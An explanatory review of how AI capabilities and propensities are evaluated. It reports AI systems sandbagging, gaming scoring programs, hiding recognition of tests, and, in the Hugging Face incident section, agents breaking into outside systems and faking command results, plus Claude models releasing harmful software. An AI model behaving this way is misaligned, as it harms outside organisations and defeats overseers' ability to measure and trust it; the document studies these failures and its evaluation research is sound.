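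For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. If the model had a 0.3% chance of producing the correct answer on each attempt, the probability of 1,000 failures would be about 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), so the true chance is probably lower than 0.3%.

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, this knowledge is not a capability to answer the question under the conditions of the experiment, because the model failed in all 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 answers, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but that improvement belongs to a larger system made up of the model, the sampling and the probe. Accuracy reached 32.0% when they added missing correct answers to the list, which required someone to know those answers already.

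By this definition, however, a model needs to succeed under only one set of conditions, and it might give the answer under different ones. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested models whose written reasoning they could switch on and off. With reasoning on, the models found answers that they practically never reached without it, even though most of the questions did not require several steps. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on one test was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. Most of the gain from real reasoning came from recalling related facts. These were different models, so the experiment does not show that reasoning would recover the facts hidden in the earlier one.

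Researchers can also separate stored facts from usable ones without a probe. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the text that precedes a fact in a Wikipedia article. They counted the fact as stored if a model usually supplied it in that context, and as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. A model may correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at that club.

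The leading models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without written reasoning. Written reasoning let models recall 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems hidden. Supplying a fact in its original context is a capability, though a much narrower one than answering any question about it.

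A probe's success may also overstate a model's capability. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion was valid, and so got half right. A probe on its activations got 89.8% right. But when the researchers removed the premises, which the model needed to judge validity, a probe still ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 82% of the time, compared with 96% with them. Much of the signal therefore reflected how plausible the conclusions looked.

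*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that using activations improved predictions of whether a model's answer would be correct by at most about three percentage points over predictions from features of the prompt. The comparison in *Inside-Out* is less open to the objection that a probe relies on some questions being easier than others, because its probe ranked rival answers to the same question.

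*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines whether small models trained on sequences of nested brackets use the information that probes find in them. Probes could read three variables from the activations, including how many brackets were open and which one the model had to close next. Removing the directions for two of these variables, including the number of open brackets, hardly affected performance, but performance collapsed when the researchers blocked the attention link to the bracket that had to close next.

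### When the method matters

Many practical questions are only about whether the model succeeds, so it doesn't matter whether it reasons its way to an answer or has memorised it. A company that wants a model to translate its manuals needs to know how often the translations are good enough. A government worried about weapons needs to know whether people could get a working design from the model with the prompts and tools available to them. Internal evidence can still guide the testing. If a probe finds an answer that the model never gives, evaluators should try other prompts before reporting that the model cannot give it.

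The method a model uses matters when someone claims that the model reasons, wants to know whether it will cope with unfamiliar inputs, or needs to predict what else a correction will change. Behavioural tests can also answer some of these questions if the tester can think of the rival methods and find inputs on which they give different answers, as McCoy and colleagues did for BERT. Internal evidence is most useful when such a test is impossible, for example because the inputs that would distinguish the methods are too dangerous or expensive to try, or because a model that fails on purpose gives the same wrong answers as one that lacks the ability.

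## Whether a capability can be shown to be absent

Developers and governments often want to know that a model cannot do something, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Showing this is much harder than showing that a model can do something. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, an evaluator can show that a capability is present by finding one permitted set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds. To show that it is absent, the evaluator must rule out every permitted set, including those with prompts that nobody has thought of.

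A single failure may only mean that the prompt was poor, whereas a single success is often enough to show that a model has a capability. If a model breaks into a well-defended test server, for example, luck is not a plausible explanation, and a few more runs will show how reliably it can do so.

A test must limit the conditions it permits, because a prompt can supply the ability that the test is meant to measure. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, allow only "reasonable" prompts. In a test of French vocabulary, an evaluator may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. The researchers call a capability hidden if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the evaluator does not know which one.

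### What 300 failures show

Repeated failures do put a ceiling on a model's success rate, as long as the attempts are independent and each has the same probability of success, *p*. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the ceiling for 300 failures at 95% confidence, an evaluator looks for the value of *p* that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

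*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, its success rate is probably below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce 300 straight failures less than 5% of the time. For *n* straight failures, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

| Failures in a row | Ceiling on the success rate | Successes this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
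| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model with a success rate below a 1% ceiling can still succeed many times if people use it millions of times. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000. A test of 300 attempts would then find no successes 97% of the time, yet a million uses would produce about 100. If even one success could be a disaster, the evaluator would need about three million failures in a row to lower the ceiling to one expected success per million uses.

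The ceiling also applies only to the tasks in the test and the elicitation the evaluator used. If the 300 attempts were ten tries at each of 30 tasks, and the model either always or never solves a given task, the repeats add no information, and the ceiling on the share of such tasks it can solve is 9.5%. Someone with a better scaffold, or the means to fine-tune the model, is in effect running a different test, and the 300 failures set no ceiling on the success rate in that test.

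Sandbagging invalidates the calculation. If a model fails on purpose, all its attempts fail for the same reason, so they aren't independent, and three million failures are no better evidence than 300 that the capability is absent.

### Hubinger's argument for fine-tuning

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thinks that evaluators can largely overcome this problem by training the model on the task before they test it. Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, distinguishes tests of capabilities, which ask whether a model could do something if it tried, from tests of alignment, which ask when it would try. Each way of testing depends on a different assumption:

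| Type of evaluation | What the evaluator has to assume |
|---|---|
| Behavioural, without fine-tuning | The model is not gaming the test |
| Behavioural, after reinforcement learning on the task | The model does not avoid successful actions during training ("exploration hacking") |
| Behavioural, after fine-tuning on correct examples | The model does not manipulate how training changes it ("gradient hacking") |
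| Based on understanding the model | Not yet known |

The argument's first premise is that an ordinary test gives a model no incentive to perform as well as it can. The test doesn't correct the model for wrong answers, so a model that recognises the test can answer strategically. Evaluators who rely on such a test therefore need independent reason to think that the model isn't doing this.

Fine-tuning should reveal an ability that a model has but withholds, because each training step penalises wrong answers and adjusts the model's weights towards the right ones.

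Reinforcement learning can reveal a capability only if the model sometimes answers correctly during training, because it can reward only what the model produces. Fine-tuning on correct examples avoids this problem because the evaluator supplies the answers. To resist fine-tuning, a model would need to predict and control how the updates changed its own weights. Hubinger thinks this is so difficult that evaluators can probably trust fine-tuning tests until models are well beyond human ability.

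The argument does not apply to alignment. Training a model to set up cloud servers and run copies of itself shows evaluators whether it can do this, but not whether it would do so unprompted. Evaluators also cannot train a model out of pretending to share its developers' aims, because such a model already gives the answers that training rewards, so there is no error to correct.

Hubinger concludes that alignment tests will eventually have to depend on understanding the model, perhaps through mechanistic interpretability applied throughout training. In an earlier essay, he proposed judging developers by how well they understand what model they have produced and why, with stricter requirements for more capable models. But nobody knows how to measure such understanding reliably, and Hubinger puts a row of question marks in place of the assumption behind this fourth type of evaluation.

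If the argument is right, the best evidence that a model lacks a capability is behavioural, namely that it still fails at the task after good training on it. Greenblatt and colleagues point out, however, that fine-tuning does not help to estimate what a model could do with new tools or after a very large training run. Success after fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because the training may have taught the model the skill instead of revealing it. Mistaking a newly taught skill for an existing one is usually the safer mistake, since it leads evaluators to overestimate a danger.

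### Models with a known hidden ability

To find out whether fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities, researchers need models that they know have those abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then tried to reach that score without the password, as an evaluator would have to if they didn't know the password.

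The researchers used models with about seven billion parameters and tested four skills: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. For the three skills that require longer answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Fine-tuning on examples from one part of a subject usually recovered performance on the rest, even when each part had a different password.

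Poor examples worked less well, however many there were. When the researchers took examples from a weaker model, the locked models did better than that model but often stayed far below their performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues mention that Anthropic similarly tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. If the newer model had skills that the earlier one lacked, the test could have missed part of them.

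Reinforcement learning was less reliable, as Hubinger had predicted. It recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining mistakes, provided the locked model's visible answers included some successes. It did worse in mathematics, where those answers were often too poor to include any.

These experiments support Hubinger's argument for abilities that people can demonstrate. They provide less evidence about abilities beyond those of any available demonstrator, which evaluators of very advanced models would most want to rule out. A password is also a simple switch, and natural causes of underperformance may be more complicated. In a small experiment with 18-million-parameter models, the researchers found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired the lock later.

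Unlearning is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Greenblatt and colleagues report growing evidence that many unlearning techniques only hide the knowledge, and that jailbreaks can often bring it back. If a model fails a test of that knowledge after unlearning, the failure is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Fine-tuning can give a clearer answer if the evaluator designs it carefully. Suppose a developer tries to remove 1,000 unrelated facts from a model, and an evaluator retrains the model on 500 of them. If the model can then state many of the other 500, those facts must still have been in its weights, because it could not have learned them from the retraining. If it regains only the 500 it was retrained on, they may have been removed and then relearned.

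### The UK auditing game on sandbagging

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were deliberately underperforming. Evaluators usually don't, and they also have to avoid flagging models that are performing as well as they can. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with FAR.AI and Anthropic to test this harder task in an auditing game, in which investigators look for a property that others have deliberately trained into a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

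A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the input contained a password. Baobab, Maple and Yew did not underperform, although Baobab and Maple had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching language. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The tests covered reasoning, coding, hacking challenges, difficult science questions and noughts and crosses.

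A "blue team" of similar size then estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging. It didn't know the passwords or how many of the models were sandbaggers, but it could compare each model with a small model it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had 80 more person-hours and could also fine-tune the models.

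| Model | What it did | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Did its best | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Did its best | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Did its best | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing. After the first phase, it even concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release. The team's percentages may overstate its confidence, because winning required an estimate of at least 90% for each sandbagger.

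Most of the early mistakes came from black-box methods. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts but found many suspicious things in Yew's, including repeated use of commands that had already failed. Yew was a copy of the small honest model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected it to be more capable and took its ordinary mistakes to be deliberate.

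Changing the prompt was no better as a test. The blue team tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and expected sandbaggers to improve more than other models, but some honest models improved more than Cedar. The method did raise Oak's score on the hacking challenges by eight points, which led to the only correct verdict of the first phase.

The white-box evidence was more accurate, but the blue team didn't trust it. The team trained probes to distinguish a model's activations during honest statements from those during dishonest ones. Cedar scored high across many tests, more consistently than any other model. But the probes also responded to double negatives, which produced false alarms on Baobab. They failed a basic check on Oak, where their scores did not rise when the team told the model to underperform.

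After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried other white-box methods. Sparse autoencoders found a feature for acknowledging possibly incorrect information, and it was more active when Cedar was sandbagging. But the original model that the red team had turned into Cedar also had a suspicious-looking feature, one for refusing unethical requests, which was prominent during the tests. An investigator who saw it might have wrongly concluded that the original model was sandbagging. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes raised scores. The average increase was about 9% on tests where a model was sandbagging and about 4% on other tests. Nobody traced a circuit, so the game doesn't show what circuit analysis could have found.

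Fine-tuning was the most effective method. The blue team trained models on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar's scores rose so much across several tests that the team reversed its verdict. The team ran out of time before it could train Yew at all, or Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers later trained Oak on a hacking challenge, its score rose by about 35 points.

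Even so, a rise in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the small honest model gained ten on some reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, scores often rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves from the example. Oak's 35-point rise was much larger than the 13 points its password added, so part of the rise probably had a cause other than the end of sandbagging.

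An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do has less need to know whether it had been holding back or merely needed an example, because the fine-tuned score is the useful one in either case. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, and treat detection as a separate and harder problem. A claim that a capability is absent would then refer to the score after training.

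The training has to be on the right task, though. Training Cedar on a science question also raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on reasoning or coding did not raise its hacking score. An evaluator who had good examples only for related tasks would have wrongly concluded that Oak couldn't hack. General training to stop models from refusing requests did not help with either sandbagger, although Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it did, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues in 2025. For open-ended work such as research, evaluators may have no correct examples to train on.

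The game involved only one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier practice round, so it cannot provide reliable detection rates. In the practice round, where the red team made little effort to mislead, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest models. Both sandbaggers in the main game also came from the same original model. The red team trained the sandbaggers directly to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it in writing, as a model that decided for itself to sandbag might.

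### Looking for absence inside the model

Barez and colleagues list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, arguing that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They are strictly right about behavioural tests, since a model that fails any finite set of tests could still pass a later one. But this doesn't show that mechanistic methods can verify absence.

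In the earlier example of a model that multiplies by looking up answers, finding where the table ends would prove a limit only if the model had no other way to multiply. A mechanistic researcher therefore has to rule out every other mechanism, just as a behavioural tester has to rule out every prompt that might elicit the capability. Barez and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether an identified computation is the whole cause of a behaviour or one of several.

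Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and one of the founders of the field, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not become reliable enough to guarantee the safety of very advanced AI. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability will probably not be achieved.

Nanda's reasons are largely about the difficulty of proving a negative. Current tools introduce errors and miss features, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing to check the results against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy rules and special cases as well as cleaner structures. To rule out a mechanism for deception, researchers would need to know how much of the model they have to understand, and Nanda asks whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. He is more hopeful that they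 could find such a mechanism if it exists. On this view, circuit analysis is like behavioural testing in that it can show more easily that a capability is present than that it is absent.

Nanda considers neither behavioural testing nor circuit analysis highly reliable, but he wants evaluators to use both, since they may fail in different cases. If each method missed 20% of dangerous models and their misses were independent, both would miss only 4%. The combined figure would stay at 20% if they missed the same models. His judgement of their reliability excludes what large numbers of AI researchers might discover, which he says he cannot predict.

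A result from cryptography limits our ability to show that a capability is absent, and better tools cannot remove that limit. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret signal. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find by querying the model. For certain simple kinds of network, they proved that even a person with all the weights and the training data could not feasibly tell the altered model from a clean one.

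This worst-case result rules out any practical method for certifying every possible network as free of backdoors, whether the method examines outputs or internals. However, the result for people with full access covers much simpler networks than a language model and assumes a malicious trainer who knows cryptography. It does not show that ordinary training produces undetectable abilities, or rule out proofs about a particular model.

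### Proving a limit from the mechanism

Researchers can sometimes use a model's mechanism to prove a statement about every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 very small transformers trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head and no multi-layer perceptrons, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

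The proofs give a minimum for a model's accuracy, and therefore a maximum for how often it does anything other than answer correctly. A claim that a capability is absent is also a maximum of this kind. The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. This requires no understanding of the mechanism, but it would be impossible for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

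To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out how the models find the largest number. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copies the numbers it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The head's output is a weighted average of what each number contributes, which lets one check replace many.

The researchers proved, for example, that a model must answer correctly on the input 7, 40, 23, 12 if it does so on a set of simpler inputs. These have the same largest number, 40, and the same last number, 12, but contain at most one other value, either 7 or 23. By checking only inputs with three or fewer different numbers, the researchers covered all 16.8 million inputs. Even shorter proofs used more of the mechanism and replaced parts of the model with simple approximations.

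| Proof | What it uses | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | Nothing about the mechanism | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simpler inputs | The model's division into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shortest type | Also how the head weighs and copies numbers | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. Researchers have to assume that the unexplained parts take the most damaging values possible, rather than the typical values used in an ordinary ablation. Gross and colleagues found that a more faithful explanation gave a better guarantee for a proof of the same length, so the strength of the guarantee also measures how good the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses standards for mechanistic accounts, values the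 method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

Even the 95.3% guarantee allows mistakes on up to 4.7% of inputs, or about 787,000 of them, and the proof does not show which. A backdoor that affected one input in a million could exist without violating the guarantee. To exclude rare behaviour, researchers would need a guarantee extremely close to 100%, and in this experiment only checking every input came near that.

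The problem is worse in larger models, because small errors can build up. Errors in different parts of a network often cancel out, but unless researchers understand why, a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. If each of 50 steps could enlarge an error by 20%, the proof would have to allow for an error about 9,000 times as large as the first, even if the actual error stayed small. Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in a model with one layer, and they suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors do not build up.

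Later work has extended formal guarantees to larger networks by proving narrower claims. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) find circuits in image models that provably behave like the full model for every small change to a given set of images. Circuits found by the usual sampling methods could stop matching the model after tiny changes to the images. The guarantee does not extend beyond small changes to the given images to every image the model might receive.

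Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained formal bounds for parts of language models, mainly GPT-2. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, networks that researchers use as readable stand-ins for a model's layers. For a given sentence, they calculated a guaranteed maximum for how far a layer and its stand-in could differ across all versions made by swapping words for synonyms. The gap was substantial in every layer and larger in later ones. Retraining one stand-in with this test in mind reduced the guaranteed maximum by about 90%.

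In one of their examples, the strongest features for a sentence about growing a culture described a pathogen. After a small paraphrase, the strongest features described workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have found no sign of danger. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2, whose predicted next word changed in 21% of cases when the researchers replaced a single word with a synonym. Even in the retrained stand-in, they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive every such change.

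These bounds apply to one layer at a time, and Ladner and Althoff could not yet combine them into a proof about the whole model. They also note that a stand-in can match its layer closely and still have no feature for something unsafe, so an auditor would miss it. Such results are far from showing that a model lacks a capability such as planning. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) observes that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks.

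Even with a faster verifier, researchers would need to define the behaviour exactly. The method of Gross and colleagues can in principle prove a limit on any behaviour defined this way, such as outputting the largest of four numbers. But nobody has an exact definition of "gives useful help with a biological weapon" that a program could apply to every possible reply. Researchers would have to substitute something that a program can calculate, such as the score from a classifier trained to recognise dangerous text. The proof would then show that the model never produces text the classifier rates as dangerous, but it would not rule out dangerous replies that the classifier fails to recognise.

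## When a model recognises the test

Evaluators test a model to learn how it will behave when nobody is testing it. Their conclusions can be wrong if the model recognises that it is in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. The model may mention the test in its written reasoning or its reply, or the recognition may appear only in its activations.

Claims about propensities suffer most. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 invented chances to cover up a fraud. The model recognises 80 of them as tests and behaves well in all 80. In the other 20, it covers up the fraud 10% of the time, or twice. If *r* is the share of scenarios it recognises, and *b*₁ and *b*₀ are its rates of misbehaviour when it does and does not recognise them, the measured rate is

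*r* × *b*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *b*₀ = 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 10% = 2%

If real situations never look like tests to the model, its rate in use could be 10%.

Recognising a test affects claims about a model's capabilities less than claims about how it usually behaves. A model that solves a hard problem in a test can solve it, whether or not it noticed the test. Recognition makes a failure misleading only if the model also deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). A model might try harder in a test than elsewhere, but its score would still be a fair measure of what it can do.

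### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic met this problem in 2025, when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's published report on the model, describes a test with 100 invented scenarios. In each one, the model acted as an agent with a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But in more than 80% of them, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The lower rate could therefore mean that the model had become better behaved, or only that it had become better at recognising tests.

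The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared the final model with a snapshot from earlier in its training. On the 100 scenarios, the feature whose activity had increased most was one for fake or suspicious content. They measured activations only on the prompts, so the feature could not simply have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. For each possible next token, they calculated

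amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

If the new model gives a token a logit of 2.0 and the old one gives it 1.5, the amplified logit at α = 1 is 2.5. The amplified model's outputs identified the scenarios as tests more frequently, and often sooner. In one case, its output identified a test where Sonnet 4.5's had not mentioned one, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may recognise a test without mentioning it.

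Neither result showed that recognition affected the model's behaviour. To test whether it did, the researchers steered the model away from recognising tests and ran the scenarios again. They tried 14 directions in the model's activations, ten of which were autoencoder features. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for the other gives a direction that roughly represents the contrast.

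| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Any strong disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also steered it along ten random features with the same strength. Random steering reduced the model's remarks about tests less than the original steering did, and it produced no misbehaviour. The increase in misbehaviour under the original steering was therefore probably related to recognising tests.

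The 8–9% rate is the highest from 14 directions, tested at strengths the researchers chose to make the effects as large as possible without garbling the output. Most directions gave 5% or less. The highest rate is therefore not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in use. Even if this had been the only direction tested, eight cases in 100 would be compatible with an underlying rate of about 4% to 15%.

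The steering may also have done more than suppress recognition. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the written deliberation that usually precedes such misconduct, so the intervention may have impaired its reasoning. Some directions may have represented ethical behaviour as well as tests, although Anthropic thinks this unlikely because the contrasting prompts did not mention right or wrong. In 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier snapshot, the activity of the suspicious features only weakly predicted which responses would be bad.

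Anthropic concluded that recognition explained part of the improvement in scores. The earlier snapshot reacted more strongly to the same steering and in some cases misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. The final model never misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, which is evidence that training had also improved its behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. Noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so the result does not imply that it was deceiving anyone. Nobody traced a circuit, so the mechanism linking recognition to good behaviour remains unknown.

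People outside Anthropic disagreed about how much of the improvement was real. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a discussion of the system card on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that some tests look exactly like ordinary use, so the model could not have behaved well on them only because it recognised them as tests. Another replied that a model with hidden aims would usually do best to misbehave very rarely, so good behaviour on ordinary-looking tests proves little.

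The same problem soon led Anthropic not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and a false accusation of financial crime, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model had often written that it was in a test. Since all the scenarios were variants of three stories, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the others as tests without saying so.

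### Recognition that a model does not state

Researchers can measure unstated recognition more directly by comparing a probe with the model's own answers. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, did this for 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Manek used 203 contrasting pairs of prompts to find a direction in each layer that separated test prompts from ordinary ones, then used it to score 400 other prompts, half of them from tests. Manek also asked each model whether each prompt came from an evaluation or real deployment.

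The table gives results for seven of the models. The probe's score is the probability that it correctly ranks a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Probe's score at the best layer | Correct when asked | Position of the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.79 | 48% | 97% of the way through |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.75 | 62% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.73 | 59% | 3% |
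| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 77% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 51% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.87 | 51% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 52% | 43% |

The probe generally did better than the models' answers, especially for the smallest Llama model. But that model gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions. The two measures are also on different scales. A model that always answers "evaluation" gets 50% right, even if it could rank the prompts well. Choosing the best layer for each model also favours the probe.

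Manek found that evaluation awareness did not grow predictably with size within these families, contrary to what an earlier study had reported. The probe's score fell steadily with size in Gemma, and rose and fell in Qwen. In both families, the probe scored best at a layer near the end in most of the smaller models and at an earlier layer in the largest. Manek suggests that large models may register the context of a prompt before any deeper processing, so that making a test more complicated would do little to disguise it.

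The earliest signals may reflect little more than the prompt's vocabulary. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the probe worked best at the first layer, before any attention head had combined the prompt's words, and a probe can pick up vocabulary even from an untrained network. The probe also does not show whether the models use the information. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 are stronger evidence on that point.

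### What transcripts revealed about the Hugging Face break-in

Models' remarks about tests are useful only while models make them and people can understand them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness that it did not always put into words. Its written reasoning was also somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Both make it harder to tell from a transcript why a model acted as it did.

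In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved after the incident, so they could not query it, examine its activations or run it again under different conditions.

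About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and were looking for a way to cheat. METR used AI agents to sort the reasons given by 100 of the attackers, and counted more than one reason per attacker where applicable. For 97 attackers, the reasons included getting information about the program that scored the test, or access to it. For 89, they included getting solutions or records of other attempts. Information about the scoring program, or access to it, was the main reason for about 60%.

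The agents' actions give these stated reasons some support. One agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software it had to attack in the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards.

METR could also conclude that the agents had not simply misunderstood their task. Many wrote that the attack was out of scope, which is fairly strong evidence because a model that had mistaken the attack for part of its task would have had no reason to write this. METR found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the exercise. Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

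METR could not test whether the stated reasons caused the behaviour. With access to the model, investigators could have given it solvable tasks, or told it exactly how the scoring worked, and seen whether it still joined the attack. The terms of the inquiry also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, which METR considers one of the central questions such investigations should answer, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

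METR was sometimes unsure what a passage of reasoning in the transcripts meant, and there was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The agents had also faked command results in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the examples METR found were small trials that were easy to spot, but if an agent had hidden its tracks successfully, METR might have found no evidence of it.

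These agents recognised that they were in a test and behaved worse because of it, attacking an outside company to learn how to get a better score. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use.

### Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents

Anthropic could investigate its own 2026 incidents in more ways because it could still run the models. During cybersecurity tests, four Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later revised this account and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' statements alone.

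For the fuller assessment, the researchers read the written reasoning, interrupted the transcripts to ask questions, and examined activations. They also edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points. They studied three of the four incidents in depth.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software on the internet while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as a sign of reality. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but it interpreted the evidence differently depending on the context.

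The researchers then looked for signs that the model privately doubted it was in a simulation. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. For 19% of the actions in which the model referred to a simulation (44 of 234), the description suggested that the environment was real. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. With it, the researchers found traces of words such as "perhaps" in 11.6% of positions where the model was describing its surroundings as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Anthropic calls this evidence weak because the first tool's descriptions can include false details and the difference found with the second is small.

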